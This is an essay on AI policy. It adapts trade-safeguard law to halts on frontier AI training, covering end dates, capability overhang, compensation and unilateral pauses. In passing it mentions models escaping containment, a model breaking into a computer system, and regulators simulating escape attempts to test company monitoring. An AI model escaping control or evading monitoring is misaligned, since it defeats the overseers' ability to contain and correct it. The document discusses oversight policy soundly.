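The pace of AI progress may also change. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in AI research. Any time limit set by a law in 2027 could therefore be unsuitable by 2029.

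### Whether the danger will pass by a known date

Safeguards are meant for industries whose trouble is temporary, and some AI dangers may be temporary too. For example, Anthropic delayed its training partly to improve the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Engineers can schedule much of that work over weeks or months.

It is much harder to predict how long alignment will take. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up, and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*. Lifland thought that making the risk very small would take many years, and doubted that researchers were only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence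 with high confidence. Eight years would be ample on Amodei's view but perhaps too short on Lifland's.

One could reply that the EU's steel safeguard had an end date even though nobody knew in 2018 when the world would stop making too much steel. The date was a deadline for the EU to decide what to do next, not a prediction of when the problem would go away.

That is a good argument for a fixed date on which officials must decide again whether to keep a restriction. It is weaker support for the eight-year cap, which ends the restriction even if officials find that the danger has not lessened. The EU got around the cap by replacing its steel safeguard with tighter quotas under another rule. An AI regulator under a similar cap would have to let training resume unless it had a replacement ready.

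### The cost of ending too late and too early

A safeguard that lasts too long makes consumers pay more, and the industry may put off becoming competitive. If the safeguard ends too soon, factories may close, but the government can still help the workers or give the firms more time in other ways. It therefore makes sense for a safeguard to lapse unless the government justifies keeping it.

Some opponents of AI restrictions see the harm they would do in a similar way. Daniel Castro (2026), president of the think tank ITIF, called a ban on advances in AI a profound mistake that would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research and productivity. Amodei fears a different harm, that authoritarian governments might build powerful AI first. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he wants to slow it.

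MIRI's draft treaty reflects the opposite fear. It argues that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence prematurely, even once. If that is right, no later correction could make up for ending a restriction too early.

Whether to extend a restriction depends heavily on the probabilities. Suppose another year of restriction costs $500 billion in lost benefits, and a disaster would cost $50 trillion. The extra year is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone would accept the extra year for a much smaller reduction, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would reject any extension.

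A restriction with no end date can also do permanent harm, because people who die waiting for a cure do not benefit when it is lifted. So the fear of disaster does not justify an indefinite halt without review. But that fear does make automatic expiry hard to defend, especially if the halt would lapse because a divided legislature failed to agree before the deadline.

Conditions for ending a pause can also fail because a president can influence when they are met. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a president who disliked the pause could quickly staff the new department with people who would write weak rules, while one who wanted it to last could leave jobs unfilled. A general halt that expired on a fixed date and was followed by a licensing system would avoid some of this. Companies could then train a frontier model only if they met published safety conditions. The bill's charters could serve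 as the licenses, but only after its open-ended pause had finished.

### Evidence of a harm that has not happened

Trade investigators can measure an industry's sales, employment and losses, even if they disagree about the cause. To find a threat of injury, they need facts showing that serious harm is "clearly imminent". A regulator that estimated a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe from the next generation of models could not meet that test, yet many people would consider 2 per cent far too high.

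The Sanders and Casar bill errs in the other direction. It would ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason points out that one trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and that the sponsors say today's AI can automate such research. On that reading, the bill would outlaw leading companies' existing models, and officials would not have to show that a particular model was likely to cause harm.

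A halt also makes its own renewal harder to justify, because officials cannot observe how larger models behave if companies don't train any. Officials who review anti-dumping duties face a similar problem, since a successful duty leaves little dumping to observe.

A regulator could get around part of this problem by examining companies' precautions. It could simulate a model's escape attempt to see whether a company's monitoring caught it, or hire experts to try to steal the model. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that all frontier companies give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Such evidence could show whether a company was ready to contain a model that behaved badly, though not how a future model would behave.

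Amodei also wants rules that block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He wants officials to follow a well-defined process so that their decisions are not arbitrary or secretive. Lifland agreed that governments should be able to block models, but he expected disputes over their judgments because the science of assessing AI risk is still so weak.

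The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials could check whether companies were complying without agreeing on how dangerous each model was. They would still have to judge the danger when deciding whether to lift the limit.

### Loosening in steps, and what builds up during a halt

A government can cut a safeguard duty from 20 per cent to 15 and watch how imports respond. If they rise more than it expected, the harm usually builds over months. If a government raised a limit on AI training, developers might produce a model that is only slightly better than the last, or one with a dangerous new ability, and they might not find out which until they had trained it.

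Raising the ceiling in small steps would still be safer than removing it all at once, since developers and regulators could study each model before allowing a larger one. But the regulator would need the power to reverse a step. Progressive liberalization gives exporters confidence by ruling out reversals, so this part of the safeguards design would need to change.

Some critics argue that a pause would make AI more dangerous once the pause ended, because chips and training methods would improve in the meantime. They call this build-up of unused progress an overhang. Suppose methods become twice as efficient every year and the same money buys twice as much computing every two years. After a four-year halt, a company and its competitors could each run the equivalent of a training run 64 times larger than their last one, for the same cost. Without the halt, they would have reached that level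 through a series of models, and people could have tested each one.

Supporters of a pause reply that much of the overhang might never build up. Companies would invest less in chips if they could not train larger models, and researchers need large experiments to develop some methods. The critics can answer that companies would still buy chips to run existing models and could test many ideas on small ones. Both sides are probably partly right, so the size of the overhang would depend on what the pause covered.

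The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that continuing research greatly reduces the effect of delaying a training run. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its research, so it can start the delayed run with better methods.

Amodei has also proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve later models. He calls this a "waiting period", but it is unrelated to the gap between safeguards. A government agency could lengthen the delay. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

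Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day delay after each model would put off superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day delay by 37. They explain that companies would continue their research with the previous, only slightly less capable model. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures are not an independent check on Lifland's.

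If that model is roughly right, a halt on large training runs alone would leave much of the overhang, and limiting the computing used for research as well would make it smaller. In either case, raising the ceiling in steps would keep companies from using all the accumulated progress at once.

### What if a new danger appears during the waiting period?

AI companies, like exporters, could need a waiting period between restrictions, in case a regulator kept finding new emergencies. Without one, a company might spend years building a data centre and never get to complete a large training run.

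But in the example, the regulator could not restrict training again until 2043. If researchers discovered in 2036 that a new model could help amateurs make a deadly virus, the regulator would have to let companies build larger models for seven more years. Few people would accept that in exchange for predictable rules.

The law could make an exception for new dangers, but officials could probably describe almost any incident as new. For example, a second escape might involve a different company, kind of model or fault.

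The treaty's exception for safeguards of 180 days or less is a better starting point. An AI law could likewise let a regulator impose several short halts but limit how often. After reaching the limit, the regulator would need the legislature's approval for another halt. This would give companies some protection from constant interruptions and still let the country respond to an emergency.

### Who should compensate whom?

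Trading partners can seek compensation for a safeguard because it takes back a promise, but a government that halts AI training will not usually have promised to let companies train whatever they liked. If a company's poor security caused the halt, compensating it would make taxpayers pay for the company's mistake.

The case for compensation is stronger when the halt also covers careful companies. They would lose money because of a competitor's failure, and some might have expensive chips they could not fully use. A government that had to pay them would also have a reason to end the halt promptly.

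The compensation could be large enough to stop a government from acting at all. Ortutay reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, and its investors presumably expected it to keep training better models. A government could borrow the idea behind the three-year delay on retaliation and owe no compensation at first, but for AI that period would have to be much shorter, perhaps the length of the provisional halt.

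A halt that covers every company already gives the careful ones something in return, because no competitor can overtake them while they wait. That may explain why people at rival companies ask for coordination. Fortune (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc slowdowns.

A halt could also hurt countries without leading AI companies by delaying better medicines or cheaper software. MIRI's draft treaty encourages them to join by letting only members carry out certain AI activities, under international supervision. That is closer to a penalty for staying out than to compensation for what members give up.

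### Acting alone and answering for it later

A steel tariff helps a country's steelmakers whatever other governments do. But a training restriction mainly stops a country's own companies from building dangerous models, so models built abroad could still harm its people.

Fudan University describes the objection that if a single laboratory paused, competitors would overtake it and no one would be much safer. The proposal the university discusses therefore requires leading laboratories in several countries to stop together and prove that they have done so. Anthropic has set similar conditions for a global pause. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, doubts that Anthropic really wants to slow down.

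A country's lead limits how long it can halt training without falling behind. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese companies kept up their pace, an American halt of 200 days would use up all of a six-month lead and more than half of a twelve-month one. A four-year halt would last four to eight times as long as the lead.

Even so, it may be good to begin with domestic regulation, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious about an agreement. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development only as fast as it needed to keep its lead. A provisional halt would suit this plan because it would give negotiators a deadline.

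Later review would be harder to apply to AI training. The disputes over American steel and Ukrainian cars each took about 20 months to reach a decisive ruling. If a panel decided that late that a halt on training had been unjustified, companies could resume training. But if it decided that a government should have stopped a dangerous model, people might already have copied the model, and nobody could get it back.

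WTO members can challenge a safeguard, but the WTO treaty gives them no way to complain that another member failed to impose one. With AI, a government's failure to restrict its companies could be the main danger to other countries. MIRI's draft treaty therefore bans all its members from developing superintelligence. It also requires them to support, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop countries outside the treaty from developing it.

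### Keeping the procedure and changing the durations

A regulator could adopt the provisional stage of a safeguard with few changes. It would need authority to halt training before the evidence was complete, a deadline for justifying a longer halt, and a ban on renewing the emergency halt without a full investigation. The deadline should depend on how quickly investigators can study an AI incident, which might take much less than the 200 days allowed for a provisional safeguard.

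The duty to publish findings and hear objections would also suit a restriction on AI training, though officials would have to keep some details secret. A full explanation of how a model broke into a computer system, for example, could help someone repeat the attack. An independent body could check the evidence withheld from the public.

Reviews would have to come much sooner than the halfway point of a four-year measure. A law could require one each time the length of the tasks the best models could complete doubled on an agreed test. It could also set a maximum interval between reviews in case progress stalled. At METR's November 2026 rate, that would mean three or four reviews a year. During a full halt, the regulator would need other signs of change, such as how much computing power a company needed to match an older model.

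The end date would need the largest change. When it arrived, the legislature could be required to vote publicly on whether to continue the restriction, with strict licensing taking effect if it failed to decide. Companies would then have a reason to prepare for the licensing conditions, but only if they believed the government would keep them, much as the owners of a protected factory have little reason to modernize if they expect another extension. The same rules would have to cover halts ordered for national security, since the United States has used that justification to keep steel tariffs with no end date.
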